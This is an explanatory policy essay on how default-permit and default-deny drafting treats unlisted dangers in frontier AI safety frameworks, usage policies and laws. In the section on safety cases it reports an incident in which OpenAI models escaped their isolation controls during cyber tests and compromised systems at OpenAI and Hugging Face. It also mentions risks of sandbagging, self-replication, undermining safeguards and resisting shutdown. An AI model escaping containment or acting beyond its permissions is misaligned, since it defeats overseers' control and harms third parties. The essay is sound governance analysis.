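# Default-permit and default-deny drafting in frontier AI safety commitments

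## Lists, defaults and the cases nobody listed

A rule based on a list also determines what happens to unlisted cases, whether or not its author intended it to. A *default-permit* rule lists the forbidden things and allows everything else. A *default-deny* rule lists the permitted things and forbids everything else unless someone approves it. The unlisted cases are the rule's *residual category*.

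Lawyers and computer scientists have long argued about the two defaults. The choice now matters to the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because they set many of their limits by listing dangers or uses, while models keep gaining abilities and customers keep finding uses that no drafter had in mind. Most of these limits appear in three kinds of text. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A *usage policy* tells customers what they may and may not do with a company's models. A government contract sets the terms on which a ministry or agency may use the models, which can differ from the terms for ordinary customers.

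### One rule drafted both ways

An archive that holds old manuscripts could post one of two signs in its reading room. The first reads "No food, drinks or pens". The second reads "Readers may bring in pencils, paper and laptops. Ask at the desk about anything else." Both are meant to keep the manuscripts clean, and on most days they give the same result, with pencils allowed in and sandwiches kept out. The results differ when a reader arrives with a handheld scanner, which the archivist never thought about. The first sign lets the reader bring it in, while the second requires the reader to leave it at the desk until the archivist has looked at it and agreed.

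An *approval gate* is a point that a case cannot pass until a named party has reviewed and approved it. A default-deny rule without one bans every new case.

Any rule of this type has four parts: a scope, a list, a default, and someone who decides the doubtful cases. The scope of both signs is the set of objects that readers carry into the room. Loud conversation is outside that scope, so it does not fall into the residual category; some other rule governs it, or none does. A default-deny rule with a narrow scope can therefore look strict while leaving nearly everything to whatever default operates outside it. For private persons, that outer default is usually freedom. Vöhringer (2021), in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law*, writes that in legal orders that recognise individual liberty, people may do as they please without the state's permission unless a legal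 norm prevents it.

The list can name things, as the two signs do, or describe them. If the archivist adds "or anything else that could damage a manuscript" to the first sign, the addition is a *catch-all clause*, which extends a list to unlisted cases by describing their purpose, user or effect. The sign is still default-permit, but its residual category is smaller, and the argument about the scanner is now about whether its lamp harms old ink.

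*Interpretive authority* is the power to decide, when it matters, whether a case is on the list, such as whether chewing gum is food or a tablet is a laptop. Under either sign, the reader will often decide alone at the door, and the archivist will hear of it later or never. This weakens the second sign, because a reader who is sure that a tablet counts as a laptop won't stop at the desk to ask. Deciding whether a case is on the list is a separate power from approving a case that is off it, and a text can give the two powers to different people.

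Defaults can also nest. Suppose the first sign becomes "No food, drinks or pens, except water in a closed bottle". The exception, called a *carve-out*, is itself a list that leaves some cases unlisted. The scanner is still allowed because the ban doesn't cover it, but coffee in a closed cup is banned because it is a drink and the carve-out covers only water. The sign names neither object. The results differ because the outer list is default-permit and the list inside it is default-deny. An exception to the exception ("but no water at the parchment tables") would flip the default again. A text with several layers therefore has no single default, and the reader has to find which layer an unlisted case falls in.

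### Fail-safe defaults in computer security

The best-known argument for default-deny comes from engineering. Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for controlling who may use what in a shared computer in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, "fail-safe defaults," is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A program or user starts with no access, and the system identifies the conditions for granting it. They credit the principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser.

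They give two main reasons for denying access by default. First, designers of a large system will have thought too little about some of the objects they are protecting, and it is safer to deny access to those objects, which correspond to the residual category. Second, both permission lists and exclusion lists will contain errors, but errors in a permission list tend to be easier to detect. If an engineer leaves an entitled user off a permission list, the system refuses that user and people find the error quickly. An intruder left off an exclusion list gets in, and in normal use perhaps no one notices.

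Saltzer and Schroeder describe the aim of a secure system as preventing all unauthorized use. To prove that a system achieves this, one would have to show that its designers had anticipated every threat. A list of exclusions depends directly on that foresight and a list of permissions depends on it less, though someone still has to foresee what permitted users might do with what they are allowed to use.

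Two other parts of the paper are relevant to written rules. The principle of "complete mediation" requires a check on every access to every object, because a default does not apply to a request that is never checked, as with the tablet in the reading room. The glossary also defines a "prescript", a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives someone a chance to judge whether they need it. An approval gate in a policy or contract serves the same purpose.

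Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings, not laws. Where a design breaks one, the designer should check that the resulting trouble is accounted for or unimportant. It also isn't always obvious which default is safe. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the fail-safe default with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. If that door jams shut, it still protects the shopkeeper from theft but endangers customers in a fire. The engineering argument for default-deny is strongest where a wrongful refusal does little harm and a wrongful permission does a lot, and that balance varies from one subject to another.

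### The *Lotus* judgment and what silence means

The classic statement of the opposite default comes from international law. On 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas. The Turkish ship sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that Turkey had no right to try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

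Much of the argument was about the default. France maintained that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that gave its courts jurisdiction. Turkey maintained that its courts had jurisdiction unless this conflicted with some rule. The Court sided with Turkey, reasoning that international law comes from the free will of independent states and that "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." It also gave a practical reason. If a state always had to cite a universally accepted rule in its favour, its courts would often be unable to act, because no such rule would exist. The wording of the question before the Court already favoured Turkey's default. The Court noted that the two governments had asked which principles Turkey had violated, if any, and not which principles authorised the trial.

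Later lawyers drew from this judgment the "*Lotus* principle", that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* rejects this view, which Loder attributed to Turkey and took the majority to have accepted. It sums up the view as holding that "every door is open" until a treaty or a settled custom shuts it.

The majority held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a permissive rule allows it, which is default-deny. It found wide discretion, limited by particular prohibitions, only for what a state does at home, such as trying a person in its own courts for acts committed abroad. The standard authority for default-permit therefore also contains a default-deny rule, and which rule applies depends on where the state acts.

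The main criticism of the principle is that it treats the absence of a prohibition as permission. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law". In its 2010 opinion, the court looked for a prohibition, found none, and concluded that the declaration did not violate international law. Simma (2010), in *Declaration of Judge Simma*, agreed with most of the opinion but objected to this step. He argued that acts the law does not prohibit can be anything from "tolerated" to "permissible" to "desirable", and that the law may be deliberately silent on an act. A tolerated act is "not illegal", which is a weaker claim than saying it is legal. The same doubt applies when a usage policy omits some use of a model. The company may have welcomed the use, tolerated it, or never thought of it, and readers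 cannot tell which from the text alone.

Serdy (2026) defends the *Lotus* judgment but accepts a related limit on it. The lack of a rule against an act does not give anyone a right to do it or excuse breaking another rule. If the first sign lets a reader bring in a scanner, the reader must still respect copyright. Serdy also notes that treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982 now leave criminal jurisdiction over collisions to the flag state of the accused officer's ship or the officer's state of nationality. Governments thus added a specific rule for this unlisted case, starting some 25 years after the judgment.

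Scholars dispute whether the broader principle survives. Vöhringer argues that it has lost its original foundation, because some norms, such as the ban on torture, now bind states that never consented to them, but that conduct is still presumed lawful until someone shows that it breaks a prohibition. Hulsroj (2024), in *The emptiness at the heart of international law*, calls the principle empty and notes that the Court's creators wanted judges to balance the interests equitably where no specific norm existed. Under that approach, unlisted cases have no fixed default, and a judge decides them by that standard. Vöhringer's account seems to better describe how courts now proceed, while Hulsroj's is mainly a proposal for change. Simma's objection stands on either view, because presuming that an act is lawful doesn't establish whether the law approves of it.

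### How courts read a list

Many texts never state a default, so the reader has to supply one. American courts do this partly with "canons of construction", presumptions about what the words of a statute mean. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) explains the one that matters most for lists, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which holds that a text that names one thing implicitly excludes what it does not name. If a statute names certain grounds for liability, a court may conclude that there are no others.

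The *expressio unius* canon treats a list as complete, so an unlisted item is permitted if the list contains prohibitions and prohibited if it contains permissions. If the archivist had written only "Readers may bring in pencils, paper and laptops", the canon would turn the sentence into a default-deny rule with no approval gate, because nobody had thought to mention the desk.

Drafters who worry that a closed list will miss something often end it with general words. Read literally, "No pens, markers, paint or other items" would ban everything, including spectacles. Courts avoid that result with *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), which limits the general words to things that resemble the listed ones. Wexler (2020) traces the use of the phrase in reading statutes back to at least the early seventeenth century. Under a related canon, *noscitur a sociis*, courts read a broad word more narrowly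 in light of the words around it.

The difficulty is deciding what the listed things have in common. If the theme is that pens, markers and paint all leave marks, the scanner may come in, but a scanner with a strong lamp may have to stay out if the theme is harm to manuscripts. Ziemnick (2025) calls this search for a common theme the weak point of both canons and reports that some scholars worry judges use it to bring in their own policy preferences. Ziemnick proposes that judges openly consider several possible associations and name the one they rely on. The general words at the end of a list therefore leave much to whoever has the authority to interpret them.

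"Including" and "such as" mark the listed items as examples. American copyright law defines both terms as illustrative and not limiting, so its list of eight categories of protected work does not by itself rule out a ninth. *Expressio unius* mostly stops applying when a list uses these words, and the general term has to set the boundary. "No harmful items, such as pens" is therefore a rule about harm. It covers a bottle of acid, which a bare list of pens would miss, but it also leads to more arguments about what counts as harmful.

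None of these canons binds a court absolutely. The Congressional Research Service stresses that text and context can rebut them and that they can conflict with one another. Some are defaults for doubtful cases. Under the rule of lenity, for example, a court resolves ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It is also unclear whether the canons affect how people other than judges read a text. Chen (2025) tested four of them on more than 1,500 ordinary speakers of English. *Expressio unius* changed how participants construed ambiguous text, while *noscitur a sociis* and a rule about which words a modifier attaches to did not seem to. Mostly customers and company staff apply a usage policy day to day, so a drafter who cares about unlisted cases does better to write down the default than to rely on a canon to supply it.

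Another canon covers *incorporation by reference*, the practice of setting a text's limits by pointing to other laws or policies instead of stating them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a statute that refers to a specific provision adopts that provision as it stood when the legislature passed the referring statute, while a statute that refers to a general body of law adopts that law as it stands when the dispute arises. The canon applies to statutes, and the parties to a contract can choose otherwise, but they face the same choice about whether to include later changes in the law. This matters for the "any lawful use" clause in some government contracts, which lets the customer use a model for any purpose the law does not forbid. If the clause follows the law as it changes, a legislature can expand or narrow what the customer may do without either party amending the contract.

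## How safety frameworks treat dangers they do not name

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each framework lists a few dangers and, for each one, describes at least one *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. The companies have revised their lists several times and still disagree about what belongs on them, so a danger that one framework lists can fall into another's residual category.

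### From a listed danger to a safeguard

Safety frameworks all work in much the same way. A company chooses the dangers it will track, sets a threshold for each, tests its models, and adds safeguards or stops work when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. Cyberattack is one of three kinds of danger that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks. By August, OpenAI thought Astra might reach Critical, the higher of the framework's two cyber thresholds, and ran more evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that with suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, and the designation triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

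When the framework came out in April 2025, it did not specify those safeguards. For a Critical capability, it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate ones, so the company could end the halt by writing the missing standard itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came near the threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead.

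All this happened because cyberattack was on the list. A model may proceed if it stays below every threshold or if the list omits the danger it poses. An omitted danger is also harder to notice than a low score, because the framework requires nobody to test for it. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point about computer systems that allow access unless a rule excludes it.

For dangers that a framework lists, the default can switch from permit to deny. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Doubt then became a reason for stricter treatment. In May 2025 the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for weapons assistance, but released it under the stricter "ASL-3"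 safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. Google DeepMind has applied a similar rule to models that reach one of its thresholds. Its staff write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body has to accept it before general release. A model suspected of skill in virology therefore needs clearance that is not required for an equally worrying skill that nobody listed.

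The company judges whether its own model has reached a threshold. Anthropic assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who implements the policy. The hardest calls so far concern the threshold for automating AI research. It can be met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the pace it would have without significant help from AI, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to produce further acceleration. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

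Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors in a prospectus that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall pace. Outsiders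 cannot check the claim about pace, because Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts confidential.

### What the companies list

The table lists the dangers for which five companies have set thresholds. The Meta and xAI texts date from 2025, and either company may have since replaced its list.

| Company | Text | Listed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
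| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons |
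| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use, chiefly for weapons and cyberattack; loss of control |

Anthropic's list has no entry for customers who use its models to hack, but the company still acts on that danger. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed a release because, without matching safeguards, criminals were more likely to misuse the model and the model itself was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Insofar as the worry was about customers, Anthropic acted at its own discretion, since no threshold required the delay. The policy expressly allows such caution, but this protects the public only while the company chooses to exercise it.

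Anthropic can address new dangers in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must explain how Anthropic decides which catastrophic risks to assess, and must cover at least the listed dangers. This requirement doesn't attach any particular safeguard to a new danger. To change the list itself, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose an amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

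The entry on automated research also contains something close to a catch-all clause. Anthropic recommends that a developer that reaches this threshold make a strong argument that no user or team will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm of any kind. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk loosely, giving "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as one example, so the clause could cover dangers that have no entry of their own. But the clause is in the policy's column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

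OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Dangers that might matter but don't yet qualify for tracking can become "research categories". In April 2025, the five research categories were long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risk. OpenAI studies these dangers and may set thresholds later, but until then a model's strength in one of these areas does not require extra safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee.

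The requirement that a danger be measurable is the most questionable of the five. It is reasonable for a threshold, since nobody can enforce a limit without a way to test it. But as a condition for listing a danger, it leaves dangers in the residual category because the company doesn't understand them well. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had included a standing process for finding "unknown unknowns", so someone was at least responsible for looking for such dangers.

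Google DeepMind says on its policy page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, that it will keep developing the text as it identifies new risks, and the company decides when to do so. The list of risks has grown between versions, which suggests that the promise has some substance. Meta's 2025 text provided for periodic threat-modelling exercises that could add new catastrophic outcomes. xAI's 2025 framework included specific tests, such as a requirement that its models answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. A numerical limit like that is easy to check, but it covers only the queries chosen for the test.

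### When a rival moves first

A framework can also allow a developer to relax its requirements for a danger that the framework does list. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's wording had the same effect, because its upper thresholds applied when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model no longer does so once a competitor has released an equally capable one.

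Anthropic moved furthest from its original commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold for AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the industry. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and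 the world could end up less safe.

A short appendix on competitors is all that remains of the unconditional promise. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that kind of argument, it will delay until it matches them. Both are default-deny rules, but they apply only in these scenarios. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak protections, Anthropic is no longer in the lead and its rivals are not all careful, so neither commitment applies. For cases the commitments don't cover, the policy says only that Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause.

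One procedural check remains when Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that others are already creating the risk. The board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This check is internal to the company, and its value depends on how willing the board and the Trust are to refuse.

### A model with strong powers of persuasion

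Suppose a company trains a model that can shift the political beliefs of millions of people through ordinary conversation. The model is mediocre at biology, hacking and AI research, and it does not resist its developers. Whether its release needs special clearance depends on the company and the year.

OpenAI's framework of December 2023 tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The top level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and it rated its o1 model medium for persuasion in 2024. Version 2 of the framework, in April 2025, removed persuasion from the tracked categories and did not make it a research category. OpenAI said it would address the risk through the Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), its ban on using its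 products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

There is a case for that choice. Persuasion does harm gradually, through many conversations that each look innocent, and investigators who monitor real use may learn more about it than laboratory testers. Persuasion also fits poorly with the requirement that a danger be immediate or irreversible. But a threshold can hold a model back before anyone uses it, while the usage policy that replaced it restrains customers only after release and depends on the company catching them. The policy also does not cover a model that manipulates people without a customer asking it to.

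Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. Version 3.0 of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described it as a new category for persuasiveness. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the April 2026 version still lists the category among the misuse risks. Google DeepMind would therefore evaluate the hypothetical model and apply mitigations if it reached the threshold.

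The company has also tried to show that persuasion can be measured. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments in which researchers record participants' attitudes and then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets material without AI, another talks to a model that has no explicit instruction to manipulate, and the third talks to a model that does. The researchers then measure attitudes again, look for changes in behaviour and debrief the participants. They measure both whether the manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily the model attempts it (propensity). Google DeepMind still calls the threshold "exploratory", and results from recruited volunteers may not carry over to an election. Even so, the work weakens the argument that persuasion must be left off a framework's list of dangers because nobody can test for it.

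Anthropic's policy has no entry for persuasion. A Risk Report could cover the model if it met Anthropic's own criteria, and mass manipulation could plausibly count as destabilising global systems, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to conclude that it does. Meta's and xAI's 2025 lists also omitted persuasion. Going by these texts alone, four of the five companies could release the model without testing the ability that makes it dangerous.

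### Europe's open list and California's closed one

Legal texts now exist alongside company frameworks, and the two best known treat unlisted dangers in opposite ways. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks by considering how their models could affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and working out which of those effects could amount to a systemic risk.

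That second duty is a catch-all clause that covers risks by their effects, so a signatory can't dismiss a new danger just because the Code doesn't mention it. Once a signatory has identified a systemic risk, it has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and it undertakes not to proceed if it isn't. This narrows the residual category considerably, but the signatory looks for the risks and makes the first judgement about them, with the Commission's AI Office supervising. A company that doesn't look hard will find few new risks, and the AI Office would have to show that the company should have found more.

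OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which changes how they must treat the persuasive model. OpenAI, for example, dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025 but accepted the Code's requirement within months.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk with a closed list. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in property damage, and it must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or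 something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

A model that swings an election does none of the things the statute lists. It might qualify if it defrauded people of more than a billion dollars on its own initiative in one incident, because the statute counts theft by false pretences. But political persuasion is not covered, however much damage it does, unless the legislature amends the definition. The benefit is that developers know what the law covers and courts do not have to decide what destabilises a society.

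SB 53 also gives company frameworks legal force, by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it or face civil penalties. Companies have responded by writing separate documents for the law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its main policy. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. Regulators may therefore have the least power to enforce the documents that contain the broader promises.

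### Proposals to require proof of safety first

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must argue that a model is safe before proceeding. Under a threshold, the developer may proceed unless someone shows that the model is dangerous. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI endorsed a version of the safety-case approach for training as well as release. The company wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

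An incident earlier in the year shows why the company moved the checkpoint ahead of release, since a check at release would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests, escaped the controls isolating them and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

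Whether a safety case covers unlisted dangers depends on the claim it has to prove. Persuasion, for example, remains out of scope if the developer must show only that the model won't help anyone build a biological weapon. It is in scope if the developer must show that the model won't cause catastrophic harm, but someone still has to think of it. The main benefit is that a second person reads the argument before the model moves to its next stage and can ask what it leaves out. This helps less if that person works for the developer. Anthropic's policy favours having outside bodies decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough, but presents this as a recommendation for the industry.

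Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different trigger on 30 November 2026. The Next Web reported that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Because these limits do not depend on any named danger, the persuasive model would have to stop at the same limit as other models of the same general strength, even if nobody had considered persuasion.

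General strength is hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, a limit based on perplexity would have its own residual category of abilities that grow without improving the score. Persuasion learned through reinforcement learning could well be one of them.

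In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The plan has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limits would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Like the Altman and Brockman limits, this wait would apply to a model regardless of its particular dangers. Anthropic has started with a smaller version and will experiment with a two-week delay.

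Johnson reports that Amodei considers two ways to pace AI development. Governments could cap the computing power used for AI research, or block the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology, and suggests that Congress empower a federal centre to decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei does not propose a general halt, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

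Such a law would be default-deny if developers needed permission before they started training, because a slow agency would then hold the model back. If the agency could only order a pause when it saw a danger, training would continue until it acted, and an unlisted danger would get through whenever officials were slow, short of staff or unaware of it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make releases default-deny by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the two rival proposals in Congress rely more on evaluations and a power to block, according to Transformer's December 2026 survey of the bills. None of the three had become law by 4 December. Even under the MONITOR Act, an official who tests only for weapons and hacking could approve the persuasive model in good faith, because a default-deny rule leaves it to whoever grants permission to foresee the dangers.

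### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) likewise asked who stands to benefit most from the rules. The charge has some merit for approval gates. A company with billions in revenue can more easily afford safety cases, auditors and a few months of delay than a new competitor can, so a rule that burdens everyone equally on paper may still protect the leaders. Anthropic's policy acknowledges this problem and calls for an effort to spare smaller developers. A trigger set high enough would apply only to the leaders, though they would still have an interest in where it was set.

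Other critics share the suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion, that the companies propose too little. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answering Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter post the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf objected to Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can impose none. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejected Trump's view that no regulation is needed but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

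Amodei's later plan partly answers this objection, since it would let the government block risky training. A company's interest in a rule also doesn't show that the rule is bad. The suspicion is more justified about who writes the test. So far, the dispute over how to measure a model's general strength has been between OpenAI, which proposed the measure, and Anthropic, which thinks it measures the wrong thing. Any limit they agreed on would restrict their own models.

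## How usage policies treat uses they do not mention

Safety frameworks mostly apply before a company releases a model, and usage policies apply afterwards. The large AI companies write their usage policies mainly as lists of prohibitions, so a customer doesn't need permission for a use that the list doesn't cover. The companies also have several default-deny rules, which restrict certain requests, customers and countries.

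### Fifteen prohibitions and a reference to the law

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, contains fifteen sections of "Universal Usage Standards" that bind every user. They prohibit hacking, weapons work, disinformation, surveillance, fraud and sexually explicit content, among other things. Each section introduces its examples with "This includes", which suggests that its heading determines what is prohibited. A customer who invents a new way to sabotage a power grid breaks the rule against compromising critical infrastructure, even though no example describes the method.

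Anthropic's usage policy does not present its fifteen headings as examples, so a harm that fits under none of them falls into the residual category. Anthropic writes that it intends the policy to prevent "real-world harm", but this is a statement of purpose, and the policy has no general prohibition on such harm.

The first heading, on illegal activity, covers some uses that the policy does not mention. It forbids customers to "violate any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction", a catch-all clause that incorporates those laws by reference. When a legislature bans a new use of AI, Anthropic's customers there presumably lose permission for it on the same day, without any change to the policy. The clause also lets Anthropic cut off a customer who breaks the law without waiting for a prosecutor to act. It does little about uses that no legislature has considered yet, which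 include many new uses of AI.

In Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, the nearest equivalent to the current clause was a ban on "any illegal activity" under a heading about weapons and regulated goods. A reader could have taken the ban to cover only contraband and trafficking. The current clause has its own heading, which makes such a narrow reading harder.

The policy also states that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", provided that the use itself complies. A missile manufacturer may therefore run its payroll with Claude, Anthropic's model, but may not write targeting software with it. According to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), this paragraph is new. It doesn't appear to permit anything that the old text prohibited, but it makes explicit what the old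 text left unsaid, that the ban on weapons work does not exclude arms makers as customers.

Two of the fifteen sections end with carve-outs. The section on hacking "does not prohibit" security research on systems that the customer owns or has authority to test. The surveillance section also allows tracking that people have agreed to, aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation, authorised security research, legal research by police and courts, and journalism, "provided these activities are not used for the purposes prohibited above". This proviso removes much of the carve-out's protection. A reporter who uses Claude to work out who runs an anonymous account is doing journalism, but the same section prohibits unmasking people in order to harm them. Because exposure often harms the person exposed, the reporter would have to argue that harm was not the aim.

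Customers judge all these questions first, since they can start work without telling Anthropic what it is. Anthropic's Safeguards Team, which monitors use, judges them second. Rijo points out that the previous version let Anthropic act if it learned "that you have violated" the policy, while the new one lets it act if it suspects "that you may have violated" the policy. This lower threshold matters most for borderline uses, because Anthropic can now restrict a customer before settling whether the use is on the list. Anthropic can also now warn or limit customers as well as suspend them.

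### Conditions on high-risk uses

Anthropic's usage policy sets conditions on some uses that are lawful and welcome but could badly hurt the person they affect. It lists eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status. If a customer uses Claude to produce a recommendation about an individual in one of these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it. The individual must also learn that AI was involved.

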